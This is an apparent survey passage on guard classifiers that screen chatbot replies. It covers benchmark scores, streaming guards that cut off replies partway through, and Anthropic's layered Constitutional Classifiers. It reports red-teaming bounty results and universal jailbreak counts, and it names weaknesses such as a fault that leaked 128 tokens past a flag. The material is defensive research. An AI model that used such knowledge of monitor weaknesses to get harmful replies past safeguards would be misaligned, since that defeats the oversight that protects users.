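|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 400 | 50.0% | Replies to requests for help with harmful acts |
| SafeRLHF | 5,978 | 55.2% | Questions and answers with safety labels |
| BeaverTails | 3,021 | 57.4% | Questions and answers with human labels for 14 kinds of harm |
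| WildGuardTest | 1,689 | 16.7% | Replies to ordinary requests and to attacks |
| Aegis 2.0 | 813 | 48.5% | Conversations labeled under NVIDIA's policy |
| XSTest-Response | 446 | 17.5% | Replies to a set of requests chosen to expose excessive caution |

The tests overlap less than their similar purposes suggest. XSTest includes many harmless requests that sound dangerous, so a guard that reacts to alarming words will do badly on it. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes SafeRLHF as a sibling project of BeaverTails, yet guards score much lower on it. The largest GuardReasoner, which trained partly on BeaverTails data, scores 87 on BeaverTails and 70 on SafeRLHF.

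The next table gives F1 scores from the comparison that Lenin and colleagues published in November 2026. The size is in billions of parameters.

| Guard | Size | HarmBench | SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | WildGuardTest | Aegis 2.0 | XSTest-Response | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 83.3 | 42.5 | 68.6 | 66.4 | 63.7 | 88.9 | 68.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5 | 4 | 85.3 | 63.2 | 83.3 | 77.6 | 84.9 | 86.9 | 80.2 |
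| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 88.2 | 63.8 | 83.8 | 80.7 | 75.2 | 93.8 | 80.9 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 86.3 | 64.2 | 84.4 | 75.4 | 83.2 | 94.7 | 81.4 |
| Shieldstral | 3 | 87.0 | 62.0 | 85.0 | 80.4 | 87.2 | 93.5 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 | 87.2 | 70.5 | 86.6 | 78.9 | 86.1 | 92.1 | 83.6 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | 0.8 | 96.4 | 81.7 | 83.0 | 71.9 | 83.5 | 85.4 | 83.6 |

HaloGuard 2.0 has the highest average, by 0.06 points. The comparison comes from employees of Astroware AI, which makes HaloGuard. They took the rival scores from the Qwen Team's report and from Calvi and colleagues instead of running those guards. They also chose HaloGuard's thresholds on these six benchmarks and based some of its training data on its mistakes on them, though they kept the test items out of that data. When they chose the thresholds on half of each benchmark and scored the guard on the other half, its average was 83.3, slightly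 below Qwen3Guard's.

HaloGuard's position depends entirely on HarmBench and SafeRLHF, and the published scores on each may not come from the same replies. For SafeRLHF, Lenin and colleagues used 5,978 replies, and Calvi and colleagues used 2,000. For HarmBench, Lenin and colleagues used 400, and Liu and colleagues used 602. The choice of replies can change a score greatly. *FanarGuard* (2025) reports an F1 of 90 on SafeRLHF for a guard called PolyGuard-Qwen, while the HaloGuard comparison reports 63.3. The two sources agree within two points on that guard's scores for BeaverTails and WildGuardTest.

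On the other four benchmarks, HaloGuard averages 81.0, Qwen3Guard 85.9 and Shieldstral 86.5. HaloGuard's score is still good for a guard a tenth of Qwen3Guard's size that has to decide before it sees the end of the reply, but the table does not show that HaloGuard is the most accurate.

### How many harmful replies get through

Across all 12,347 replies, HaloGuard 2.0 missed 19.5% of the harmful ones and raised false alarms on 14.3% of the safe ones. Almost three-quarters of the replies come from SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, so these rates mostly reflect the guard's performance on those two datasets. Its miss rate ranges from 6.4% on XSTest-Response to 30.1% on WildGuardTest, and its false-alarm rate from zero on HarmBench to 27.0% on Aegis 2.0.

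Training a guard to raise fewer false alarms can make it miss more harmful replies. In one experiment during HaloGuard's development, the team relabeled 19,033 borderline replies as safe and trained the guard on them without adding similar harmful replies for contrast. False alarms fell by half, but recall fell by 17 points. The team concluded that the guard had started to treat whole topics as safe.

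Liu and colleagues report recall for a wider set of guards on five of the six benchmarks, leaving out Aegis 2.0. The table also gives the time per exchange.

| Guard | Size | F1 on replies | Recall on replies | Milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 65.1 | 53.6% | 29 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 64.4 | 52.5% | 62 |
| WildGuard | 7 | 77.9 | 72.3% | 74 |
| GuardReasoner | 8 | 81.0 | 79.9% | 792 |
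| Qwen3Guard-Gen, "controversial" counted as unsafe | 8 | 81.3 | 83.0% | 64 |
| REALGUARD | 8 | 81.6 | 83.0% | 57 |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 8 | 81.4 | 86.3% | 244 |

The two Llama Guard versions missed nearly half of the harmful replies. A difference in policy probably explains part of this. Both versions scored about 90 on XSTest-Response but only about 44 on SafeRLHF, which may label some replies harmful that Meta's policy permits. A company that installs Llama Guard with its default policy would still let those replies through. Even the guards with the best recall in this comparison missed about one harmful reply in seven.

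Artificial Analysis's comparison with NVIDIA scored only requests, so it doesn't show how well guards judge replies. Of its 7,232 requests, 5,083 come from ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to a public chatbot. A guard's score on requests can be a poor guide to its score on replies. In the HaloGuard comparison, PolyGuard-Qwen averages 87.0 on requests and 72.9 on replies, while WildGuard averages 85.8 and 81.4. The best setting for a guard can also differ between requests and replies. Liu and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard scored higher on requests when its "controversial" label counted as safe (83.7 against 76.5), but higher on replies when it counted as unsafe (81.3 against 79.1).

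### Errors in the labels

Mistakes in the benchmarks account for some of these misses and false alarms. Lenin and colleagues audited an intermediate version of HaloGuard 2.0 and attributed 66.6% of the errors to the guard and 19.4% to wrong labels. If the released guard's misses split the same way, its miss rate on clearly harmful replies would be closer to 13% than 19.5%.

That estimate is probably too favorable, because the audit covered only cases where the guard and the label disagreed. It would have missed any case where the guard agreed with a wrong label and the benchmark counted the verdict as correct.

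Wrong labels made up a larger share of the errors on requests than on replies. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that an audit of 1,420 errors by the company's input guard classed 51.5% as wrong labels, 45.6% as real errors and 2.9% as controversial. Only 3% of the false alarms came from wrong labels, so nearly all the wrong labels were on requests that a benchmark labelled harmful but the company considered harmless. The share may be larger partly because the input guard makes fewer mistakes of its own. In both audits, the company judged the labels by its own policy.

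### Results in 17 languages

Lenin and colleagues trained a second version of HaloGuard 2.0 on about 1.06 million replies in 17 languages. They tested it on PolyGuardPrompts, in which about one reply in six is harmful. The test uses the same 1,709 conversations in every language, so differences in scores between languages mostly reflect the language and the quality of the translation.

| Language or group | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | F1 |
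|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.6% | 4.7% | 87.1 |
| Ten other European languages | 5.8% | 5.2% | 85.5 |
| Arabic | 7.4% | 6.2% | 82.7 |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 7.5% | 6.0% | 83.1 |
| Thai | 12.0% | 10.0% | 73.9 |
| Hindi | 22.2% | 12.8% | 64.2 |

The guard's miss rate for harmful replies was nearly five times as high in Hindi as in English. It also raised more false alarms in Hindi, so a lower threshold would reduce misses but add to an already high number of false alarms. The guard is worse at telling harmful replies from safe ones in Hindi, even though its training data included Hindi.

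Its average F1 across the 17 languages was 83.1. Among the other models scored on the same labels, the best was a Qwen3Guard model with 4 billion parameters, at 78.1. Llama Guard 4 scored 53.4. As with the English guard, Lenin and colleagues used mistakes on the benchmark to design more training data, which may have widened the lead.

The 4.6% miss rate in English also calls for caution. The English-only HaloGuard missed 30.1% of harmful replies on WildGuardTest, which comes from the same project as some of the data translated for PolyGuardPrompts. The multilingual guard was trained on PolyGuardMix, which was built by the same team as PolyGuardPrompts. The two sets share no conversations, but they probably reflect similar ideas of what counts as harmful, much as Llama Guard's first test followed Meta's policy. A company with a different policy should expect more misses in every language,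 including English. Misses may be even more common when users switch languages within a message, because every training conversation was in a single language.

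## Classifiers that judge a reply as it is written

Most chatbots display a reply while the model is still writing it. If a guard checks only the finished reply, the user may have read the harmful part before the check is done. A company can hold the reply back until then, but the user sees nothing in the meantime. A streaming guard scores the reply token by token and can stop it partway through.

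A streaming guard has to judge incomplete text. Lenin and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins by naming what someone would first need to make a compound. The reply could turn into a refusal, a textbook overview or a working procedure. Besides ordinary misses and false alarms, a guard can therefore make two timing errors. It can stop a reply that would have stayed safe, or stop a harmful one after the user has seen the harmful part.

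### A score for every token

The simplest approach is to run an ordinary guard repeatedly on the reply so far. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) names two companies' tools that do this, which treat each fragment as a complete reply. Repeated checks also waste computation. A guard that rereads a 320-token reply from the beginning every 32 tokens processes 1,760 tokens in all.

HaloGuard 2.0 processes each token once. After each token, its underlying language model holds 1,024 numbers that summarize the request and the reply so far. A small extra layer, called a head, converts those numbers into a probability:

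*p_t = P(unsafe | the request and the first t tokens of the reply)*

p₂₀ is the probability that the first 20 tokens are already unsafe as an answer to that request. Later tokens don't change it. The head replaces Llama Guard's written verdict, because writing a label after every token would multiply the computation needed. The request influences every score, although the guard never scores the request itself.

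Some streaming guards use the internal states that the chatbot's own model computes as it writes, instead of running a separate language model. *Kelp* (2025) describes one such guard. In *ADTGuard*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) extend the idea by choosing, at each token, which of the model's layers to take those states from. Their guard adds about 16 million trainable parameters, a fiftieth of HaloGuard's size. But such guards need access to the chatbot's internals and work only with the model they were trained on, as Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predict, Don't React*.

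### When to stop the reply

A score for each token still has to become a decision. HaloGuard 2.0 stops the reply when either of two conditions holds:

- one token scores 0.975 or above;
- two tokens in a row both score 0.70 or above.

Here is how the rule would apply to an invented series of scores:

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p_t | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

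The guard lets token 3 pass, because 0.84 is below 0.975 and the scores on either side are low. It lets token 6 pass too, because token 5 scored only 0.66. It stops the reply at token 7, because tokens 6 and 7 both scored above 0.70. A single threshold of 0.70 would have stopped the reply at token 3, on what may have been a stray spike, and a single threshold of 0.975 would never have stopped it.

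The first condition covers very short replies. If a user asks whether it is fine to drive home after six beers, "Yes" is a harmful suggestion one token long. Lenin and colleagues rejected any rule that could not flag a reply of one to three tokens. They found that rules that require a long run of high scores do well on benchmarks because few benchmark replies are that short. Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, needs two flagged tokens in a row. The multilingual HaloGuard needs three in a row scoring 0.675 or above, so it would let the "Yes" through.

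Once HaloGuard's rule flags a reply, the flag stays even if later scores fall. This probably makes false alarms more likely in long replies, since each additional token is another chance to flag the reply by mistake.

### Finding where the harm begins

To learn when to flag a reply, a guard needs training examples that mark the onset, the point where a reply first becomes harmful. Most public datasets give each reply only one label. Copying an "unsafe" label to every token of a harmful reply would teach the guard to treat harmless opening words such as "The" or "This" as dangerous. People can mark the onset by hand, but *NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this as expensive and subjective, because whether a token is harmful can depend on distant context.

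The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes an automatic method for finding the token at which a reply becomes unsafe. For each token in an unsafe reply, several language models write continuations of the text up to that token. The version of Qwen3Guard that judges finished replies then scores each resulting reply. If at least 85% are unsafe or controversial, the token becomes a candidate for the point where the reply turned unsafe.

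That test alone would often place the onset too early, since models may continue a harmless opening in a harmful way. A second language model therefore judges only the opening and is told not to guess what comes next. The onset is the first token that passes both tests, and every token from there on gets the reply's original label.

Lenin and colleagues used two methods to mark where a reply becomes harmful. For their first training set, they had a language model act as a judge and quote the earliest harmful passage in each unsafe reply, then located the quotation in the text. They excluded replies on which two such judges disagreed. For the second set, they generated a safe opening and a harmful continuation separately and joined them, so they knew exactly where the harm began. During training, mistakes within 16 tokens of a change from safe to harmful counted three to five times as much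 as other mistakes.

Wei and colleagues train the guard without separate labels for where the harm begins. In the first round of training, every token in a harmful reply counts as harmful. In later rounds, the targets shift toward the places where the guard's own score rose in the previous round. This takes little labeling work, but it could reinforce the guard's mistakes. If the guard gives the first token a high score because the request sounds dangerous, the method will tend to confirm that token as the start of the harm.

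### A guard that judged the request

Lenin and colleagues found this tendency in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. Only 2.2% of the unsafe replies in its training set had any safe text before the harmful part.

The evidence was the test on 332 matched pairs, each made up of a harmful and a safe reply to the same request. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs. In the other 286, it gave both replies the same verdict, which suggests that it was responding to the request. Lenin and colleagues put more weight on the guard never flagging only the safe reply, arguing that a guard that took the replies into account would sometimes make that mistake. That argument is weaker, because a perfect guard would never make it either.

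The timing of the flags supports the same explanation. When the guard flagged a harmful reply, it did so a median of 40 tokens before the harmful text began. On the public benchmarks, an intermediate version of the guard raised 37.4% of its false alarms within the first three tokens. Its average score on the first token was 0.59 for safe replies that it went on to flag and 0.24 for those it did not. A first token such as "I" or "The" contains almost no information about the answer, so most of that difference must come from the request.

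A guard that relies on the request to judge the reply cuts off safe answers to alarming questions and tends to miss harm that develops in answers to innocent ones. According to Lenin and colleagues, adding more safe replies on sensitive topics to the training data does not fix the problem. The guard needs to be trained on both safe and harmful answers to the same request, so that the request no longer predicts the label.

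### What the correction gained and lost

The second training set has 106,043 replies, about half of them unsafe. The team built it around the first guard's mistakes. They paired each safe reply with a harmful reply to the same request, of similar length and vocabulary. In 51.2% of the unsafe replies, the harm begins after a safe opening.

In an earlier attempt, the two replies in each pair came from different language models. A guard trained on these pairs handled 88% of the matched test pairs correctly, but its average F1 on the six public benchmarks rose by only 0.16 points. Lenin and colleagues suspect that the guard had partly learned to recognize which model wrote each reply, and they then had a single model write both. The same process produced the matched test pairs and the corrective data, so a high score on those pairs can reflect familiarity with that process as well as skill.

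The corrected guard was better at basing its verdicts on the reply, but its scores for safe and harmful replies were closer together, so no single threshold separated them well. In an early round, its average F1 on the benchmarks was 69.1, below the first guard's 72.8. The team therefore combined the two guards by averaging each parameter across them. The released version of the combined guard had an average F1 of 83.6 and raised 38% fewer false alarms than the first guard.

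Averaging brought back some of the old weakness. In another comparison from an earlier round, recall on harm that begins partway through a reply was 72.6% for the corrected guard alone and 47.6% for the equal average. The average had the better benchmark F1, at 81.0 against 76.3, and the team chose it for release. Lenin and colleagues suggest that a company more concerned with catching harm early could use a mix closer to the corrected guard. They give no matched-pair result for the released version, so it isn't clear how much of the shortcut remains.

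On WildGuardTest, the gain appears to have come from fewer false alarms. The false-alarm rate fell from 14.1% with the first guard to 4.9% with the released one, while the miss rate rose slightly, from 28.7% to 30.1%.

The multilingual HaloGuard may be more prone to the shortcut, because its main training set doesn't mark where unsafe content starts. Training therefore treats every token of an unsafe reply as unsafe, including the first.

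### How soon other guards react

In published tests, Qwen3Guard-Stream usually flagged an unsafe reply by the end of its first harmful sentence. The Qwen Team had people mark that sentence in 813 unsafe replies, and the classifier's first flag fell within it in nearly 86% of them. Kavumba and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter version on the same replies. It flagged 89.9% by the end of the marked sentence and 2.2% later, and it never flagged the other 7.9%.

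However, the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of those replies, so a guard that checked only the request and flagged the reply immediately would score very well. Kavumba and colleagues also count any flag before the end of the marked sentence as on time, and the set contains no safe replies for measuring false alarms. The test measures lateness well but gives little evidence of whether a guard flags replies too soon.

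Fang and colleagues examined that question using 300 replies in which people had marked the first harmful token. Qwen3Guard-Stream and a second streaming guard both tended to flag replies before that token. The researchers attribute the early flags to overreaction to individual keywords. The matched-pair result suggests that an alarming request could also cause them, and the researchers' comparison can't separate the two causes.

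Guards react more slowly to harder material. In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how many sentences of each harmful reply in WildGuardTest a guard needed before flagging it. Qwen3Guard-Stream caught 33.8% of these replies in the first sentence, 52.8% within two and 67.3% within six. The SentGuard classifier, which judges at the end of each sentence, caught 83.5% in the first and 94.4% within six. It wrongly flagged 4.5% of safe replies, about the same as Qwen3Guard-Stream's 4.0%.

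Training on partial replies accounts for much of SentGuard's speed. A version trained only on complete replies caught 53.9% of harmful replies in the first sentence. But Yu and colleagues count from the start of the reply, not from the point where it turns harmful, so the request alone could have triggered an early flag. The low false-alarm rate is some evidence against that, because WildGuardTest contains many safe replies to harmful requests.

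Harm is even harder to detect in replies from models that write out their reasoning first. Qwen3Guard-Stream detected it within the first 128 tokens in 66.8% of 569 replies that included such reasoning. The Qwen Team attributes the difficulty to the reasoning's informal, loosely organized style.

### Leaked text, delay and buffers

A streaming guard may catch a harmful reply only after some of the harmful text has appeared on the user's screen. If the harm starts at token 200 and the guard flags it at token 212, the user may have seen up to 13 harmful tokens. Those tokens could contain half a sentence of vague introduction or the most important quantity in the reply.

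Lenin and colleagues advise companies that can't accept any leakage on the most severe topics to hold back a short buffer of text. With a 20-token buffer, the user in this example would have seen only the first 192 tokens when the guard fired, none of them harmful. A 10-token buffer would have let three harmful tokens through. At 50 tokens per second, the 20-token buffer delays the text by 0.4 seconds. A buffer doesn't help if the guard never flags the reply.

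The guard's speed also matters. On one high-end Nvidia H100 chip, HaloGuard 2.0 takes 22.2 milliseconds to score a token for one conversation and 23.7 milliseconds to score one token in each of 64 conversations at once. The published figure of 0.37 milliseconds per token is 23.7 divided by 64. It fairly measures the computing time used per token, but each user still waits 23.7 milliseconds for a score.

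At that rate, the guard can keep up with a chatbot that writes about 42 tokens per second. With a faster chatbot, the company would have to slow the display or show text the guard has not yet scored. Lenin and colleagues expect that a standard optimization they had not applied would make single conversations much faster. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested, less than an 8-billion-parameter chatbot took to write one token.

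SentGuard, by Yu and colleagues, shows the user only text that has passed its check. While the chatbot writes one sentence into a hidden buffer, SentGuard checks the text up to the end of the previous one. Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying replies that averaged 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, with 36 milliseconds per check. Pausing the chatbot for each check would add 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds. Checking while the chatbot writes adds only 36 milliseconds, for the final piece, as long as each piece takes longer to write than to check. At 320 tokens per second, the chatbot writes pieces faster than SentGuard can check them, and the delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

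Those figures describe when the reply finishes. The first words are delayed by more, because the user sees nothing until the chatbot has written the first piece and the guard has approved it. At 20 tokens per second, a ten-token piece takes half a second to write.

A buffer also lets the system replace bad text before anyone sees it. The Qwen Team combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a 40-token buffer and a program that discards flagged text and has the chatbot try again, up to five times. On a set of mostly harmful requests, the share of replies that another model classified as safe rose from 47.5% to 85.7%. Rewriting made users wait for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 101 when the chatbot wrote out its reasoning first.

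### Predicting where a reply is heading

Guards trained to detect where harm begins learn to flag a reply once its text is already harmful. Kavumba and colleagues instead trained a guard, StreamGuard, to predict how harmful the finished reply is likely to be. For each partial reply in training, four language models wrote four continuations each, and another guard scored the 16 results. The average score was the target StreamGuard learned to predict. If 12 continuations scored 1 and four scored 0, the target would be 0.75, even if the text so far was harmless. Anthropic's streaming classifiers also learn from partial replies, but they learn to predict the label of the one reply that was actually written.

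StreamGuard missed 4.9% of the 813 replies with marked sentences, while Qwen3Guard-Stream missed 7.9%. On XSTest-Response, which has harmless requests that sound alarming, their false alarm rates were 4.5% and 4.6% respectively. Prediction therefore seems to help somewhat, but it also changes what counts as an error. Stopping a reply before any harmful text appears is correct under StreamGuard's approach but an error under HaloGuard's definition of the onset.

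Predicting the rest of a reply can also prevent false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a guard that stops a reply at the word "overdose" when the reply is about preventing one. In the paper's system, when the streaming guard flags a reply, a version of the same small model with extra training predicts a summary of the rest, reasons about the whole reply, and gives a second verdict. The system blocks the reply only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

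The researchers also retrained the streaming guard itself, using the part of the reasoning data that bore on safety. They tested each change separately, with GPT-4o as the chatbot and the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream as the original guard:

| Version | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Original guard | 17.2% | 28.4% |
| Retrained guard only | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| Second check only | 17.1% | 7.1% |
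| Both | 12.5% | 7.2% |

The second check accounts for nearly all of the drop in unnecessary refusals, and the retraining accounts for the drop in successful attacks. The second check can't catch anything that the streaming guard missed, because it runs only after a flag and can only overrule it. It will occasionally overrule a correct flag, which may be why attacks succeeded slightly more often with both changes than with retraining alone. With DeepSeek-R1 as the chatbot, the full system cut unnecessary refusals from 19.4% to 9.4% and successful attacks from 8.6% to 6.4%.

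Wang and colleagues report that the total running time was close to the original guard's, because the second check runs while the chatbot keeps writing. But the reply stops only when the second check also returns "unsafe", and that check can take up to 1,024 tokens of its own. Unless the company holds the text back in the meantime, users will see more of a correctly flagged reply than they would with a guard that stops at the first flag.

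## Layered classifiers in front of commercial chatbots

Most of the guards described so far are open models that anyone can run on a shared benchmark. The companies behind the largest chatbots also build private guards, and some of the strongest cover a few subjects where a detailed answer could help someone kill many people. Anthropic trains its guards, called Constitutional Classifiers, to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they are not meant to catch a dangerous diet plan or a wrong drug dose.

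### Training from a written policy

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe the version of its classifiers that Anthropic introduced in January 2025. They designed it to block universal jailbreaks, which are single attack strategies that work on most forbidden questions in a domain. They reason that a person without scientific training would need correct, detailed answers to many questions to make a weapon and could not tell right answers from wrong ones, so an attack that works on only one question would be of little help.

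The training data come from a constitution that, like HaloGuard's, lists forbidden and permitted content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the permitted list includes high-school chemistry and common medications. A language model with no refusal training writes questions for each category, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The team multiplies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and combining them with known attacks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds harmless conversations from outside contractors. Anthropic can cover a new danger by editing the constitution and generating a new training set.

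The 2025 system has two classifiers. The input classifier reads the user's message. The output classifier, a streaming guard, reads only the reply and predicts whether the finished reply will be harmful.

### What the 2025 figures measured

The best-known results from 2025 come from two different systems. The one people attacked by hand was a prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Anthropic invited 405 people to a red-teaming program, an organized attempt to defeat a safeguard to test it, and about 183 actively participated. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours and could earn up to $15,000 for a report.

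Each participant tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions. A language model scored the replies against a checklist of technical details, and a reply counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as an average reply from a model without safeguards. None of the 113 reports succeeded on all ten questions. One seemed to at first, but it had benefited from a software fault that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier flagged the reply. The system refused nearly half of all conversations, which makes it unusable, so this result is weak evidence about any guard that a company could deploy.

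In tests of the prototype on a sample of the participants' prompts, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against the model's refusal training alone, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The output classifier therefore missed about a quarter of the harmful replies that reached it. The researchers measured the layers together, so this figure reflects the harder mix of attacks that gets past the input classifier.

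Later in the same paper, Sharma and colleagues describe a usable system with smaller classifiers trained on the chemical-weapons constitution. They tested it on 5,681 attacks that used techniques absent from the training data. The guarded chatbot blocked over 95% of them, compared with 14% for the same chatbot without classifiers. On 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. They increased the amount of computation by 23.7%.

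The 95% figure probably overstates the classifiers' performance somewhat. The team chose the thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in its own collection, subject to limits on false alarms. The attacks, some of which targeted classifiers, came from a fixed list, whereas a real attacker can change an attack after each block. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* mentions a bounty program in which someone found one universal jailbreak. That may have been a separate program, since Sharma and colleagues count none in theirs.

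### Reading the request and reply together

Each of the two classifiers lacked context that the other had. In September 2025, CyberScoop's *Top AI companies have spent months working with US, UK governments* reported that government researchers with special access to Anthropic's systems had found a universal jailbreak. The jailbreak was serious enough that Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching them.

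The successor that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 replaces the pair with an exchange classifier. It checks the request first, then the reply in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes. The team used its ordinary input classifier without special training and found that it worked well when given the reply too. Running this larger model over every reply took about 50% more computation than the old pair, whose output classifier was small.

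### A cheap check before a costly one

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues put a small exchange classifier in front of a large one. The small classifier checks every exchange, and the large one checks only those the small one flags. Because a flag from the small classifier triggers another check rather than a refusal, the team could set its threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks. It sent about 10% of traffic to the large classifier.

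The small classifier needs about a third as much computing power as the large one. If a check takes one unit with the small classifier and three with the large one, running the large one on 100 exchanges takes 300 units. Running the small one on all 100 and the large one on ten takes 100 + 30 = 130 units, 77% of which the small classifier uses. Anthropic also moved to newer models and made its software more efficient, and with those changes the two-stage system needed less than a fifth as much computing power as the original exchange classifier.

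As with FreoStream's second check, the large classifier can't catch anything that the first one missed. Its role is mainly to prevent false alarms.

### A probe on the chatbot's own activations

Even the small classifier is a separate language model that has to read everything again. Anthropic's final system instead starts with a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, that uses the chatbot's own internal states, as some other streaming guards do. These states are long lists of numbers, called activations, which every layer of the chatbot's network produces for each token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a probability:

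*z_t = W · a_t + b*

*p_t = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z_t))*

Here *a_t* is the list of activations from all the layers at token *t*, *W* is the list of weights and *b* is a constant. A total of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a positive total means the probe rates the exchange as more likely harmful than not.

A probe needs very little computation. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate guard model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

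A probe that reacted to single tokens would raise many false alarms, so during training the team averages each total with the 15 before it:

*average_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15)) ÷ 16*

Suppose one token in a 16-token window has a total of 8 and the other 15 each have a total of −2. The first token alone would give a probability above 0.999, but the window's average is (8 − 30) ÷ 16 = −1.4, which gives a probability of about 0.20. If four of the 16 tokens had a total of 8, the average would be 0.5 and the probability 0.62. The probe therefore needs several suspicious tokens close together. In live use, the system keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, so that it has to store only one number. The 16-token window worked best in training, and shorter and much longer windows did worse.

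The probe is also trained on labels that cover whole exchanges, including any harmless opening. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe toward a probability of 0.5 for that opening. Cunningham and colleagues weight each token by how harmful the probe already rates it, so the probe is barely penalized for rating the opening as safe. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still counts heavily, which is necessary because one flag would stop the reply.

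The team tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, with every classifier set to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. When the probe used all of the model's layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it. It did better than the small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless science questions.

Combining the probe with the large classifier worked better than using either alone, and better than combining the small and large classifiers. The probe's scores were less correlated with the large classifier's scores than the small classifier's scores were. This fits the earlier finding on agents' actions that guards using different methods are less likely to fail together. The researchers chose the best mix for each pair on the same attacks they used to score it, although an equal mix of the probe and the large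 classifier did nearly as well.

### The final system

In the version that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe checks every exchange and escalates about 5.5% of traffic to a larger exchange classifier. For those exchanges, the system combines both totals:

*final score = 0.55 × probe total + 0.45 × classifier total*

If the probe's total is 1 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is 0.55 × 1 + 0.45 × (−3) = −0.8. The probe's score alone indicates that the exchange is probably harmful, but the combined score falls on the harmless side. The probe's score has slightly more than half the weight, so the larger classifier doesn't simply override it.

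Anthropic tested this system on real traffic for a month starting December 1, 2025, without letting its verdicts affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computation when it guards Claude Opus 4.

### Four designs under attack

Cunningham and colleagues had people attack each design in turn, trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about weapons. The maximum bounty ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail a model without safeguards would give. The "old pair" in the table is the researchers' own version of the 2025 design.

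| Design | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million queries | Attacks that answered all eight | Live traffic refused | Computation (old pair = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage system | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

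Participants estimated that the four attacks that got the chatbot to answer every question despite the old pair of classifiers took an average of 27 hours to develop. The one such attack against the exchange classifier took 100 hours. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the only serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find.

These rates don't measure the share of harmful replies that get through, because most queries in a red-teaming program are failed experiments on the way to a working attack, and one working attack can then produce many harmful replies. The final system received 198,000 queries in 1,736 hours, or almost two a minute, so scripts probably sent many of them. A participant who automates the search can add thousands of failed queries, which lowers the rate even though the guard hasn't improved.

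An attack can also succeed by this measure but give the attacker poor answers. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. This large gap suggests that a better attack might reduce accuracy much less.

### Is the improvement real?

The exchange classifier's rate of serious vulnerabilities was less than half the old pair's, but the counts behind it are small. Together the two designs received 921,000 queries, of which the exchange classifier received 24.5%. If they were equally weak, it should have had about 3.7 of the 15 vulnerabilities, and it had two. The chance of two or fewer is

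*0.755¹⁵ + 15 × 0.245 × 0.755¹⁴ + 105 × 0.245² × 0.755¹³ ≈ 0.25*

An equally weak exchange classifier would therefore do at least this well by chance about a quarter of the time. The same calculation comparing the final system with the old pair gives about 15%, so neither comparison alone rules out luck.

Pooling the three newer designs gives stronger evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, against 13 in 695,000 for the old pair. If all four designs were equally vulnerable, the chance of the old pair having 13 or more of the 21 would be between 4% and 5%. The true chance is probably higher, because this calculation treats every vulnerability as a separate discovery, and one person may submit several versions of the same idea.

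The test conditions also changed. For the two-stage and final systems, Anthropic raised the maximum bounty to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and checklists for practice. More money and better preparation should have made vulnerabilities easier to find, so the lower rates may understate the improvement. But the old pair guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, while the final system guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose own refusals may be stronger. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the choice of chatbot matters little because the classifiers provide most of the protection. The newer designs are probably harder to break, but these tests don't show by how much.

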